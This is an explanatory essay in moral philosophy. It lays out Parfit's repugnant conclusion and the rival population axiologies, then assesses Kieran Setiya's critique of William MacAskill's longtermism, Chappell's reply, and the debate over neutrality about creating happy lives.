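# Kieran Setiya on the repugnant conclusion and William MacAskill's population ethics

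## The repugnant conclusion and the main ways to value populations

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He also concludes that we should try to ensure that future civilization is big. The MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya reviewed the book for the Boston Review in August 2022, in *The New Moral Mathematics*. He granted that its premises are simple (future people count, there could be a lot of them, we can make their lives go better), but objected that MacAskill's case rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and how well off they should be.

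The dispute is mostly about population axiology. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, use the term "population axiology" for a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in how many people exist and how well those people live. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit more or less founded the subject, and the problem he named the repugnant conclusion has dominated it since.

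According to the repugnant conclusion, for any world of ten billion people or more who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, chose the name because he found the claim "very hard to accept". He asked his readers to picture drab lives, with nothing bad in them and very little good, though a life could also be barely worth living because its ecstasies just make up for its agonies. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, later summed up the good things in a drab life of this kind as "muzak and potatoes".

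The total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being, leads there by arithmetic. Put 0 at the level where a life stops being worth living, 100 at an excellent life and 1 at a life barely worth living. Parfit's outcome A has ten billion people at 100, so its total is one trillion. Each life at 1 adds 1 to the total of outcome Z, so Z overtakes A as soon as it has more than one trillion people. With two trillion it is twice as good. Making the people in A happier only postpones this: if they were all at 1,000, Z would need more than ten trillion. In general, n people at level h lose to any population at level e that has more than nh/e members, however small e is, so long as it is above zero. (Parfit himself thought that well-being allows only rough comparisons. The exact numbers are a convenience.)

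Parfit thought we should still worry about the choice between A and Z, even though nobody will ever face it. Z is impossible only because we lack the resources, and we can imagine it, since we can imagine one drab life and we can imagine there being very many. He compared this to the case of someone who believes that only the relief of suffering matters, and who therefore has to say that the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome. Pointing out that we lack the means to do this does not defend the belief.

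### The mere addition argument

If the total view were the only road to Z, the obvious response would be to drop the total view. Parfit's mere addition argument reaches the same place without summing anything. It compares three outcomes:

| Outcome | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |
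| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 |

The step from A to A+ assumes that mere addition cannot make an outcome worse. Mere addition means adding people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no injustice. In Parfit's illustration, A+ is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with a worse-off group living in the Americas, and A is the same world with the Americas empty. Parfit asked whether it would have been better if the extra people had never lived, and thought most of us could not honestly say yes. He did not ask anyone to agree that A+ is better than A.

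*From A+ to B.* Both outcomes have twenty billion people, so ordinary moral principles apply. Ten billion people lose 20 each and ten billion gain 30 each, which raises the total and removes the inequality. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) calls this premise beneficial equality. Rejecting it requires holding that losses to the best-off matter more than larger gains to the worst-off, a view Parfit called elitist.

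*From A to B.* Transitivity joins the two steps. It means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. "Taller than" is also transitive, but "friend of" is not. Suppose A were better than B. B is better than A+, so A would also be better than A+, which the first premise rules out. Therefore B is not worse than A. But most people, Parfit included, start out believing that B is worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. Given transitivity, this belief and the two premises can't all be true.

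The next round repeats the procedure by adding twenty billion people at 40 to B and then leveling everyone to 64. Each round doubles the population and cuts well-being by a fifth, so after 21 rounds we reach Z, with about 21 quadrillion people at a level just above 0.9.

The argument as it stands has a gap. Mere addition shows only that A+ is *not worse* than A, and "not worse than" may not be transitive. Parfit later illustrated this with a choice of careers. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writer's life is plainly worse than the second's. So the chain down to Z also needs the assumption that any two populations are fully comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*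 (2006) states this condition when it derives "B is better than A". In 1986 Parfit concluded only that B is not worse than A.

A second version closes the gap by also raising the original ten billion people from 100 to 101 when the ten billion at 50 are added. Everyone who would have lived in A is now better off, and everyone else has a life worth living, so this outcome looks *better* than A, not merely no worse. Leveling to 80 is a further improvement. If every step is an improvement, Z is better than A as long as "better than" is transitive, an assumption that is much harder to give up. Parfit gave an argument of this kind in the 1986 essay and said it left "little room for manoeuvre". Chappell calls the revised first step benign addition, and notes that resisting it means overriding the interests of everyone who would exist in either outcome.

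### Parfit's attempts to escape

Parfit treated these arguments as a problem to solve, not as a proof that Z is better. In *Reasons and Persons*, he looked for what he called Theory X, a theory of beneficence that would avoid the repugnant conclusion and have acceptable implications elsewhere. The theory would also have to explain why it is bad to leave future people a poor quality of life even when they would not have existed had we acted otherwise. He reported that he had not found such a theory.

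In his 1986 essay, Parfit tried perfectionism. On the way from A to Z, the best things in life disappear, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. Parfit suggested that a change that destroys one of them might be for the worse even when it brings people a large net benefit. But good things shade into one another, from Mozart down to muzak, with no obvious place to draw a line. Parfit admitted that the view seemed to him "at times, crazy".

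Thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) held that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much poorer ones, though each of the poorer lives still adds some value. To block the chain, he argued that comparisons between worlds that differ in both quality and numbers are often imprecise, so that neither world is better and they are not exactly equal either. He applied this to a leveling step in which N people fall from 101 to 99 while a million times as many rise from 95 to 99, and denied that the result is better. He conceded that this denial is not plausible in itself, but argued that accepting the repugnant conclusion would be even less plausible. This is in some tension with his 1986 essay, where he warned against rejecting one of the three beliefs in the paradox simply because it conflicts with the other two. Comparing the plausibility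 of whole sets of beliefs is a respectable method, but it will not persuade anyone who finds it more obvious that the leveling step is an improvement than that Z is bad.

Philosophers still disagree about how far Parfit got. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, objects to the implications of the 2016 view. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, argue that Parfit's work already contains all the parts of a Theory X, despite formal proofs that no axiology can satisfy every condition people want to impose.

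### The average view

The average view ranks outcomes by how well lives go on average. A averages 100 and Z averages 1, so A is better however many people Z contains. On this view, the mere addition argument fails at its first step, because A+ averages only 75.

Few philosophers accept the average view, because it gets other cases badly wrong. It implies that a world with one person at welfare level 101 is better than a world with ten billion people at 100. It also makes the value of having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since the happier they were, the higher the average that the child's life must exceed. The worst case, which most people find decisive, is Parfit's Hell Three. Suppose nearly everyone's life is at −100, and any children they have will suffer at −90. The average view counts adding these children as an improvement because their lives raise the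 average.

### The critical-level view

The critical-level view still adds up value across lives, but a new life improves the outcome only if its well-being exceeds some positive level. In the simplest version, each life contributes its well-being minus that level. If the level is 10, each person in A contributes 90, for a total of 900 billion. Each person in Z contributes −9, so its two trillion people total −18 trillion. Adding more such lives only makes Z worse, so no number of them can outweigh A.

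The first problem with that subtraction is that adding people at level 1 makes the world worse, even though their lives are worth living. It can even be worse than adding someone in torment. Seven people at 1 contribute −63, while one person at −50 contributes −60. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit thought the label unfair, since people who hold the view would also regret the lives in torment, but he could not see how the view could be true.

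A gentler version counts lives between 0 and 10 as adding nothing to a population's value. Parfit had considered a similar view in 1984 and found a different problem. In one possible future, for every person who suffers terribly, ten billion have lives just under 10. On this view, only the suffering counts, so this future is worse than one with no people at all.

Both versions also imply a milder repugnant conclusion for lives just above the critical level. A life at 11 contributes 1, so any population of more than 900 billion people at 11 beats A. If the critical level of 10 describes a reasonably good life, as John Broome, another Oxford philosopher, supposes, this result is much easier to accept. But raising the level also means that more decent lives add nothing to a population's value, or reduce it. Parfit recognized this trade-off, and no choice of level seems to avoid it.

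### The intuition of neutrality

The views so far all compare populations by assigning each a value. The intuition of neutrality is the more modest thought that adding a person with a good enough life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Jan Narveson, a philosopher whom Parfit discusses, distinguished making people happy, which is good, from making happy people, which is morally neutral. The intuition does not extend to wretched lives. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to knowingly conceive a child whose life would be nothing but pain.

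Whether neutrality favors A over Z depends on who is in them. If the ten billion people in A would also exist in Z, A is better, because each of them would fall from 100 to 1 in Z, and adding the other 1.99 trillion people, which is neutral, would not make up for that loss. If the two populations have no members in common, nobody gains or loses, and neutrality alone gives no reason to prefer A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same split in a related but stricter view, which disregards the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the outcomes, and calls that view "not a very satisfactory solution".

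Neutrality also does not block the first step of the mere addition argument, because it implies Parfit's premise that A+ is not worse than A. The next step depends on what "neither better nor worse" means. If it means exactly as good, then B is better than A because it is better than A+, and repeating the argument leads to Z. If it means the looser relation that philosophers call being on a par, then B can be better than A+ without being better than A.

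### Better outcomes and right actions

All of these views rank outcomes without implying what anyone should do. Parfit used "better" in the sense in which it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened, which is not a judgment on anyone's conduct. To derive a duty from the ranking, we need another principle, such as the act consequentialist's rule that we must always bring about the best outcome we can. Someone who doesn't accept that rule can think that an extra happy child makes the world better and deny that any couple is obliged to have one. Chappell holds this view, arguing that we need not bring about good results when doing so is too burdensome or intrudes on our control over our own bodies. In 2016 Parfit went further and treated as defensible the view that we ought sometimes to choose the worse of two worlds, because it gives the same number of people a larger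 and more equal share of well-being.

The distinction makes the repugnant conclusion less troubling, since someone can rank Z above A without being committed to working towards Z, but it does not remove the problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, stress that the conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, and nearly everyone who cares about helping strangers accepts that much about welfare. Setiya similarly gives welfare a limited role when he introduces MacAskill's project. He denies that "moral mathematics", his term for adding up well-being and discounting for probability, could be the whole of ethics, then asks whether it might still be the right way to think about the part we call charity.

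## MacAskill's use of the total view and Setiya's charge that the arithmetic misleads

MacAskill makes the case for longtermism in his opening chapter, from three short premises, and leaves population ethics to chapter 8. That chapter supplies something the premises leave out. "Future people count" could mean only that whoever lives later matters as much as we do. MacAskill also holds that the world is better for containing more people, if their lives go well enough. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes him as calling population ethics "crucial for longtermism" because it affects how we should evaluate the end of civilization. (Schliesser doubts this, since someone could want civilization to survive for the sake of the arts and sciences, say, without any theory about adding people.)

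### What MacAskill accepts

MacAskill rejects the intuition of neutrality and argues that every theory of population ethics has some implication most people would rather not accept. He thinks we can accept the repugnant conclusion, and he had already signed the 2021 statement saying so. Hyde (2023) contrasts him with philosophers who try to avoid the conclusion while keeping the intuitions that lead to it.

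MacAskill's final position is a critical-level view with a "low but positive critical level", which differs slightly from the total view. He reaches it because he thinks that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should give some weight to several. For example, if someone gives even odds to the total view and to a critical-level view with the level at 10, a life with a wellbeing of 80 adds 80 on the first view and 70 on the second. The average is 75, the same as if the critical level were 5.

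Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, regards this as a technicality. He writes that the view is practically identical to the total view when the critical level is low, so he treats MacAskill as holding the total view. This seems right for the value of the future, since a critical level of 5 reduces the contribution of a life at 80 by only about 6 percent. A level of 60 would reduce it by three quarters, which is why Plant adds that higher levels weaken the case for longtermism.

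It is less accurate to say that MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion. With the critical level at 5, no number of people at 1 can beat Parfit's ten billion at 100, but more than 950 billion people at 6 can, and a life at 6 is still not very good. MacAskill's considered view therefore avoids Parfit's exact conclusion but accepts something close to it. People who say that he accepts the repugnant conclusion are best understood as meaning that he does not think it refutes the total view.

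On either view, MacAskill hopes that future civilization will be big. He writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilization twice as long or twice as large is "twice as good". Both views imply this, because doubling the number of people at wellbeing 80 doubles the sum whether each of them contributes 80 or 75.

### The extinction sum

Setiya illustrates the consequences of this kind of addition with a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. He supposes that humanity could last another million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present size, or 800 million people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, there will be 10,000 such populations in succession, for a total of 8 trillion people. (MacAskill's figure is 80 trillion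 because he keeps the population at its present size.) A one-in-a-million chance of 8 trillion lives is worth 8 million lives in expectation. Under utilitarianism, we should maximize expected well-being, so we should cut the risk and let the million die.

Setiya words this as a chance of "saving" 8 trillion lives, which covers both preventing deaths and allowing future people to be born. Extinction in the near future would kill the 8 billion people alive now and prevent the 8 trillion from being born. The cut in risk saves 8,000 existing people in expectation, far fewer than a million. The rest of the 8 million comes from treating creating a life as a benefit on the same scale as saving one.

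Some of Setiya's objections to utilitarianism do not apply to MacAskill. Utilitarianism forbids us to give extra weight to ourselves or the people we love. It would also require us to kill a million people to get the same cut in risk, if nothing else bad came of it. Setiya grants that effective altruists, whose movement MacAskill helped to found, need not believe any of this. Their "bounded altruism" respects other people's rights, and the pledge MacAskill promotes commits people to giving at least 10 percent of their income, not all of it. But Setiya says MacAskill wants us to reason as utilitarians do about that 10 percent. The same arithmetic therefore applies to where a donor's money should go, and other people's rights do not constrain that choice.

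### What Setiya thinks is wrong with it

In criticizing "moral mathematics", Setiya objects to a premise that longtermists put into their calculations. He could still agree with a City Journal review of the book, which defends calculation on the grounds that governments had to weigh children's lost learning against deaths among vulnerable people during the pandemic, and that arithmetic can tell us what to do once we know what we value. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, quotes Setiya's statement of the premise: longtermists think "it's always better, other things equal, if another person exists", provided the person's life is good enough. Setiya says this is why extinction looms so large for them. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, quotes another passage, in which he says that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake".

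That sentence is conditional, so Setiya needs some reason to doubt the premise. One comes from a comparison, also in Steele's extracts, between world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. Many people would see a bigger gap between the first two outcomes than between the last two, while the longtermist sees the reverse. On Setiya's figures, the 99 percent catastrophe kills 7.9 billion people. Extinction kills another 80 million and prevents 8 trillion lives, so the second gap is about a thousand times as large as the first if a prevented life counts as much as a lost one.

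Setiya thinks he can see the effects of this in the book. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Population ethics*, Setiya says of MacAskill that it is alarming "how little he is alarmed". MacAskill thinks society would probably survive a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of us, and Setiya comments that the "future trillions would be safe". Part of the complaint is factual, since Setiya also doubts MacAskill's claim that crops in most regions could withstand fifteen degrees of warming, and cites the journalist Mark Lynas on how bad six degrees would be. The moral part is weaker than it looks, because someone can believe both that extinction would be a thousand times worse than the war and that the war would be the worst thing that has ever happened. But the premise does commit MacAskill to putting the prevention of extinction first when he can't work on both.

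Setiya's other reason is the repugnant conclusion. Chappell, who wrote a reply to the review, reports that Setiya swiftly dismisses the total view for implying it. This is a respectable argument against the total view, but it is too quick, because the mere addition argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming that view. It also doesn't fully address the premise Setiya is attacking. He states that premise in terms of a good enough life, so a critical-level theorist can accept it and deny that a life of muzak and potatoes is good enough. The repugnant conclusion gives us a reason to doubt that barely worthwhile lives add much to the world, but not obviously a reason to doubt that excellent lives do, and MacAskill expects future lives to be good.

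### The false-choice reply

Chappell's main objection is similar. He says that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality, because MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism and neutrality is not the only alternative. Chappell proposes two tests for a population axiology, which are that it should rank a utopia above Parfit's Z and above a barren rock. The total view passes only the second. He argues that neutrality passes neither, because it makes the utopia merely on a par with both. He has more hope for perfectionism, or for views on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, though he admits that every option has severe drawbacks.

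Chappell adds that the same puzzle arises within a single life. An enormously long life of barely pleasant moments seems worse than a century in utopia. Nobody would explain this by saying that it makes no difference whether a happy person goes on living, so the explanation must be something other than neutrality. He asks why, if we find one, we shouldn't use it for populations too.

I think the sensible verdict on this exchange depends on what the alternatives do to the extinction sum, and Chappell has an alternative of his own. In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, he holds that we have weak impersonal reasons to create a happy person, and both impersonal and personal reasons to help someone who already exists. How weak the first kind are makes a great difference to Setiya's example:

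| Weight of creating a life, relative to saving one | Expected value of the cut in risk, in lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,008,000 |
| 1/8 | 1,008,000 |
| 1/100 | 88,000 |
| 0 | 8,000 |

At a weight of one eighth, the cut in risk is only slightly better than saving a million people. At one hundredth it is much worse, and it would still be worse with MacAskill's eighty trillion people. Chappell nevertheless says that his own view entails longtermism, because "zillions" of weak reasons can add up to an overwhelming one. He is right if the future population is large enough. A hundred trillion people would be enough at a weight of one hundredth, and for any fixed weight above zero, some number of people would be enough.

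So Chappell is right that Setiya cannot argue directly from the repugnant conclusion to neutrality. But Chappell's middle way won't satisfy anyone troubled by tiny probabilities outweighing a million deaths, because that can still happen if enough extra lives are at stake. To rule it out, Setiya needs extra lives to have exactly zero weight, or their value to level off as their number grows.

### Longtermism without the extra people

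A different reply is to concede everything Setiya says about adding people and argue that longtermism survives. MacAskill makes this point himself in chapter 8, where he writes that someone who accepts neutrality might care much more about whether the future is good than about whether it is long. They would still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive and might end art and science, but they wouldn't regard the absence of future generations as a loss in itself. Plant calls neutrality a severe challenge to longtermism, and he is right about the part of longtermism that concerns extinction.

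Wilkinson argues that the rest is hard to refute. He defines longtermism as the claim that, in some of today's most important decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. This claim does not involve making the population larger. Vast numbers of people will probably live after us whatever we do, which is enough to raise the stakes of those decisions.

We can redo Setiya's sum without adding anyone to the world. Suppose the 8 trillion people will exist anyway, and we have a one-in-a-million chance of raising their lives from 50 to 90. The expected gain is 320 million units of well-being. Saving a million people yields 80 million, even if each gets a whole life worth 80. The expected gain from the small chance is again larger, this time by four to one, so swamping doesn't depend on the premise that Setiya disputes.

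But any policy big enough to change the far future also changes who is born. In Plant's example, a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. Bob has a happier life than Angela would have had, but nobody has become better off. Wilkinson reports that Setiya and Plant both appeal to the idea that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. If that is right, a policy that makes the far future happier but leaves present people worse off is never an improvement.

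Wilkinson thinks the implications of this view are too hard to accept. In one illustrative world, 8 billion present people have well-being of 90 and 8 trillion later people have well-being of 50. In another, the present people have well-being of 60 and 8 trillion different later people have well-being of 90. The second world has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. To deny that it is better, we have to say that these advantages don't settle the matter because the later people are different individuals. Steele also finds it hard to reject the principle that large enough gains to distant people can make up for losses to people nearby. She compares rejecting it to rejecting Peter Singer's principle that we should save a drowning child when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice.

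Setiya may not want to go this far. In the passage Steele quotes, he says that we should care about "making the lives of those who will exist better", and allows that we may be doing much less than we should about pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in (the permanent entrenchment of one set of values). If "those who will exist" means whoever turns out to exist, he can accept much of longtermism and reject only MacAskill's enthusiasm for larger populations. If it means particular individuals, he still has to answer Wilkinson's case. The first reading seems to me more charitable, and on that reading his charge seriously weakens the argument about extinction but does very little to weaken longtermism as such.

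The remaining dispute is partly empirical. Plant doubts that anyone can make a lasting change. He says that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended, 300 years is a short time compared with a million. Wilkinson agrees at least that opponents of longtermism would do better to argue about facts of this kind.

### "Made for us"

City Journal quotes Setiya as saying that morality isn't made *by* us, since we can't just decide what is right, but is made *for* us. It "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share." He later developed a related view in his 2024 essay *Human nature, history, and the limits of critique*. Its abstract, on PhilPeople, describes a naturalism on which human nature explains ethical knowledge. By human nature he means the natural history of the species, as society and history have shaped it, not a fixed essence.

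City Journal takes this to be the heart of the disagreement between Setiya and people who think moral facts existed before human beings did. But a view about where morality comes from doesn't settle whether it is good to add happy people. Someone could believe that moral facts are as independent of us as atoms and still think that adding a happy person is neutral, or could trace all of morality to human nature and conclude that our nature, on reflection, leads us to favor a large and happy future.

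The claim could help Setiya, because if our shared responses are the source of ethical knowledge, we have more reason to trust the common reaction to the 99 percent case and less reason to let a theory overrule it. But the premises of the mere addition argument are common human reactions too, so we can't decide which of these reactions to give up by appealing to common humanity.

He came closer to connecting the two in a talk in December 2022. Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) quotes the alternative he offered there, that "size doesn't matter in itself" and we should care about the continuation of the human story, with its unfinished business of injustice and ignorance. This gives us a reason to fear extinction that does not grow with the number of people. A one-in-a-million chance of saving the story is worth one millionth of the story's value, whether it would include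 another trillion people or another hundred trillion. But this is a view about what is valuable, and it could be true whatever morality rests on.

### MacAskill's work since the book

MacAskill's views have changed since 2022, though mostly not on the point that Setiya disputes. His 2025 essay series *Better Futures* argued for making good futures even better, and not only for avoiding extinction, which fits the quality-based case for longtermism. In April 2026, Forethought, the research organization where he now works, published *The Saturation View*, which presents a new axiology he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He offers it as a plausible candidate for Parfit's Theory X.

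On the new view, variety has value. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a map that the experiences in a world light up. Each further experience of a similar kind adds less light. In his simplified version, the map has nine cells, eight for experiences of high welfare and one for experiences of very low welfare. An amount *x* of well-being reaching a cell gives it a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), so 1 unit gives 0.5, 3 units give 0.75, and no amount gives 1. High-welfare experiences also light the neighboring cells. A world with every kind of excellent experience can approach a value of 9, while a world of barely good experiences lights one cell and stays below 1 however many people it contains.

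This blocks the mere addition argument because leveling everyone down to Z would destroy most of the variety. MacAskill now accepts the argument's premises only in versions that hold variety fixed. The concern about losing variety clearly resembles Parfit's worry about losing Mozart and Venice.

A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* called it an ad hoc patch to give barely good experiences so little of the map. MacAskill offers some independent support for the restriction (there may be no barely good version of creative insight, for instance), but he also defends it by appealing to the repugnance of the repugnant conclusion. In 2022 he treated the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant as something we could override. He now lets it help shape the theory, which is much closer to how Setiya uses it. The view still doesn't escape the conclusion entirely. If it counts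 experiences rather than whole lives, as MacAskill prefers, it allows a version of Z in which each person's ecstasies just outweigh their agonies.

MacAskill does not ask anyone to believe the new view outright, and he still sees "fairly strong arguments" for the total view as an axiology. More importantly for Setiya, the version MacAskill favors adds up well-being almost exactly as the total view does until the number of near-identical experiences becomes astronomical. He compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is basically right in normal situations. Eight trillion varied human lives would be well within the normal range, so the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would still be worth about 8 million lives.

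## Setiya's alternative: a new happy life makes the world neither better nor worse

Setiya defends the intuition of neutrality, which longtermists reject when they say that another good life always improves the world. Neutrality is also incompatible with the antinatalist view that creating a happy life makes things worse. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, imagines a third child she could have had, who would have had the best possible life without making anyone worse off, and finds it implausible that having this child would have made things worse. Setiya's dispute with MacAskill is about whether such a birth makes things *better*.

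### Broome's argument

MacAskill's most sophisticated argument against neutrality comes from John Broome's 2004 book *Weighing Lives*, as Hyde points out. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 40, or the same child with a wellbeing of 80. The argument has four premises:

1. Having the child at 40 is neither better nor worse than having no child.
2. Having the child at 80 is neither better nor worse than having no child.
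3. If neither of two outcomes is better than the other, they are equally good.
4. If two outcomes are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other.

It follows that having the child at 40 is exactly as good as having the child at 80. But 80 is obviously better, because it is better for the child and makes no difference to anybody else. So at least one premise is false, and MacAskill concludes that we should reject neutrality, which supplies the first two.

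Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, takes a version from MacAskill's book in which a woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, a child with migraines now, or a child without migraines later. This version is slightly weaker than one that compares outcomes for the same child, because the later child would be a different person, and someone could deny that one outcome is better when it is better for nobody.

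Wolfendale thinks the argument fails to account for conditional obligations. Perhaps nobody has to have a child, but anyone who has one ought to wait until the child would be free of migraines. This is a sensible account of what the woman should do, but it doesn't answer Broome, because his premises concern only which outcomes are better. To answer him, we need a ranking of the three outcomes that fits the conditional obligation.

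### Parity

Setiya offers an alternative by rejecting the third premise. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Chappell's reply to the review, he reads neutrality to mean that childlessness and the birth of a child whose life goes well enough are "on a par", which does not mean that the two are equally good. His analogy, which he admits is frivolous, is that being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay. Hyde finds the same gap in the argument, noting that Broome assumes that any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better than the other.

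The philosopher Ruth Chang developed the idea of parity, and her small-improvement test shows how it differs from equality. If two careers are exactly equal, any improvement to one must make it better than the other. But someone who can't rank philosophy above poetry, or poetry above philosophy, might hear that the philosophy job pays $500 a year more. Most people in that position would not conclude that philosophy is now the better career, so the two were never equal.

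The test leaves open the possibility that the careers can't be compared, but Chang has a further argument against this. Mozart and Michelangelo seem to be on a par in creativity, and Mozart is clearly more creative than some terrible painter. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could run from the terrible one up to Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small step could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

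Setiya can apply this test to births. Raising the child's well-being from 40 to 80 improves the outcome with a child, but on his view that outcome still isn't better than the one with no child. So the outcome with no child and the outcome with a child at 40 can't have been exactly equal. The third premise is therefore false, and Setiya can say that 80 is better than 40 while each is on a par with no child.

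The analogy with careers does not fully hold. High enough pay would make the philosophy job better than being a poet, but under neutrality a life at 80, at 1,000 or at any higher level is still only on a par with no life. There is also an obvious reason for the careers to be on a par, since philosophy and poetry offer different kinds of value. Some philosophers who otherwise like the idea of incommensurable values doubt that a mere difference in the number of people could produce parity.

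Critical-range utilitarianism looks more like ordinary parity. On this view, adding a life that is only slightly good makes the world neither better nor worse, nor equally good, while adding an excellent life makes it better. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) notes that critical-range utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion. But it would not help Setiya argue against longtermism, because MacAskill expects future lives to be excellent.

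### Whether parity breaks transitivity

The commenter who quotes Setiya's passage complains that it "completely ignores that this view violates transitivity". Chappell replies, in fairness to Setiya, that Chang's parity was never meant to be transitive.

Chappell is right, and the complaint fails because transitivity is a condition on "at least as good as", which means either better or exactly equal. Neither relation holds between childlessness and either birth, so the condition has nothing to apply to. The only remaining ranking is that 80 is better than 40, and a single ranking can't form an inconsistent chain. Parity itself isn't transitive, but this is no more paradoxical than the fact that two towns can each be within ten miles of a third without being within ten miles of each other.

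So parity answers Broome's argument as stated. But it must still be consistent with transitivity when other people's wellbeing also changes, and the more serious objections start with those cases.

### How neutrality cancels harms

Broome anticipated the appeal to something looser than equality and objected that the resulting neutrality is "greedy", because it swallows up real harms. A case with two people is enough to show how:

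| Outcome | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | does not exist |
| Second | 80 | 40 |
| Third | 70 | 60 |

Going from the first outcome to the third harms Ann and adds Bob. Harming Ann is bad and adding Bob is supposed to be neutral, so the change should make things worse. But the third outcome is better than the second, since the same two people exist in both and Bob gains twice what Ann loses. If the first outcome were better than the third, it would also be better than the second. That would contradict neutrality, because the second outcome only adds Bob to the first. So the first outcome is not better than the third, even though Ann is worse off in the third. The same reasoning applies if the harm to Ann is much bigger. With Ann at 41 and Bob at 80, for example, the total is still higher than in the second outcome.

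Good effects can disappear in the same way. In a 2025 online symposium about extinction risk, one participant presented an argument credited to the philosopher Teru Thomas, who may have got it from Tomi Francis. It compares four outcomes, with dashes for people who don't exist:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
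| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B looks better than A, because it replaces a life not worth living with two that are. The argument shows that a believer in neutrality can't say so. B is exactly as good as C, because each contains one person at 5 and two at 2. The participant then calls D better than C, saying its total is higher. Both totals are 9, but the argument only requires D to be as good as C, and changing the 6 to a 7 would make D's total higher. So D is at least as good as B. If B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D is just A with a happy person added, so under neutrality it can't be better than A.

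The argument assumes only that "better than" is transitive, not that two outcomes must be equal or one better than the other, so parity doesn't block it. Someone who cares a lot about equality might deny that D is as good as C, but D would still count as no better than A if person 3 were at 100 instead of 6.

One defender of neutrality in the symposium allowed the ranking of two outcomes to depend on which other outcomes are available. The objection was that outcomes needn't be options for anyone, since they could come about by accident, and it is unclear what the alternatives would be in that case. Another reply was that D is better than C only if the people in question already exist. On that view, someone planning the population of an empty planet could defensibly choose either. Replies like these are more promising as accounts of what we owe to people than as rankings of worlds, and two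 commenters noted that some recent theories of this type are explicitly about obligation. Setiya could make his view about obligation too, but he would then need more than the claim that having a child is on a par with not having one.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* reaches a similar result using gambles. Suppose we toss a coin. With the first gamble, Ann alone exists at 41 if it lands heads, and Bob alone exists at 41 if it lands tails. With the second, both exist at 40 on heads and neither exists on tails. Each of them has an even chance of existing either way, and a slightly better life under the first gamble, so the first seems better. But neutrality implies that none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the second. One person at 41 is on a par with nobody, and by the reasoning about Ann's harm, one person at 41 isn't better than two at 40. Under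 a principle the paper calls Negative Dominance, a gamble can't be better than another unless at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. This is probably the premise that a defender of parity should reject.

### Welcoming people once they are born

Another of MacAskill's arguments against neutrality, as Hyde reports it, is that the world seems better to him for having his nephews and nieces in it. City Journal quotes Setiya's answer: "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing." But Setiya says it doesn't follow that you should have seen the birth beforehand as an improvement in the world. City Journal asks how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to be an improvement.

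Setiya had earlier discussed a related problem in *The Ethics of Existence* (2014). A patient learns that any child conceived in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability. People with this disability regard their lives as good and happy, though they face hardships they would rather have avoided. The patient has no urgent reason to conceive now and will have the same number of children either way. Most people would say that the patient should wait. But if the patient doesn't wait, nobody would expect a loving parent to wish, a few years later, for a different child.

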